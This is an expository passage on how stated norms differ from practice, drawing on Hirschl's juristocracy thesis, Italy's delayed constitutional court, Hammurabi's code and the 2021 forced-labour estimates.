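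Courts can also protect the strong from the weak. In *The Political Origins of the New Constitutionalism*, Hirschl described a worldwide transfer of power from elected bodies to judges. In his book *Towards Juristocracy* (2004), he argued that established elites often support this transfer when they fear that elections will go against them. One of his examples is South Africa, where the white government had long rejected a bill of rights while only other people lacked protection, but became interested in one as majority rule approached. The bill of rights also protected the Black majority, so protecting a declining elite need not harm everyone else.

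### What people do about the norms they state

Surveys of stated norms can show what people recognize or endorse. To learn whether people follow a norm, researchers have to look at what they do when they would benefit from breaking it.

Constitutions show how far written norms can differ from practice. Nearly three-quarters of constitutions now in force provide for constitutional review, according to Ginsburg and Versteeg's *Models of Constitutional Review*, and many of these belong to countries that are not democracies. In Italy, the Christian Democrats supported a constitutional court while they were helping to write the 1948 constitution and didn't know who would govern under it. Once in power, they delayed setting it up, so the court existed only in the text of the constitution until it began work in 1956. The left had opposed the court in the constitutional assembly but championed it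 once in opposition.

Hammurabi's laws raise the same difficulty. Thousands of contracts and court records survive from the period, and hardly any refer to the code, so scholars disagree about whether judges applied it or whether it was mainly a monument to the king's justice. The promise to the widow and the orphan is good evidence that Babylonians expected a king to say such things, but it doesn't show how often widows won their cases.

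Behaviour is also hard to interpret. A government that obeys a court may respect the law or may fear losing the next election, and its conduct looks the same either way until it feels sure of winning. The most useful cases are therefore those in which the strong have something to gain and little to fear from breaking a norm. No country's law now allows one person to own another, and few people anywhere would defend slavery. Yet the International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021.
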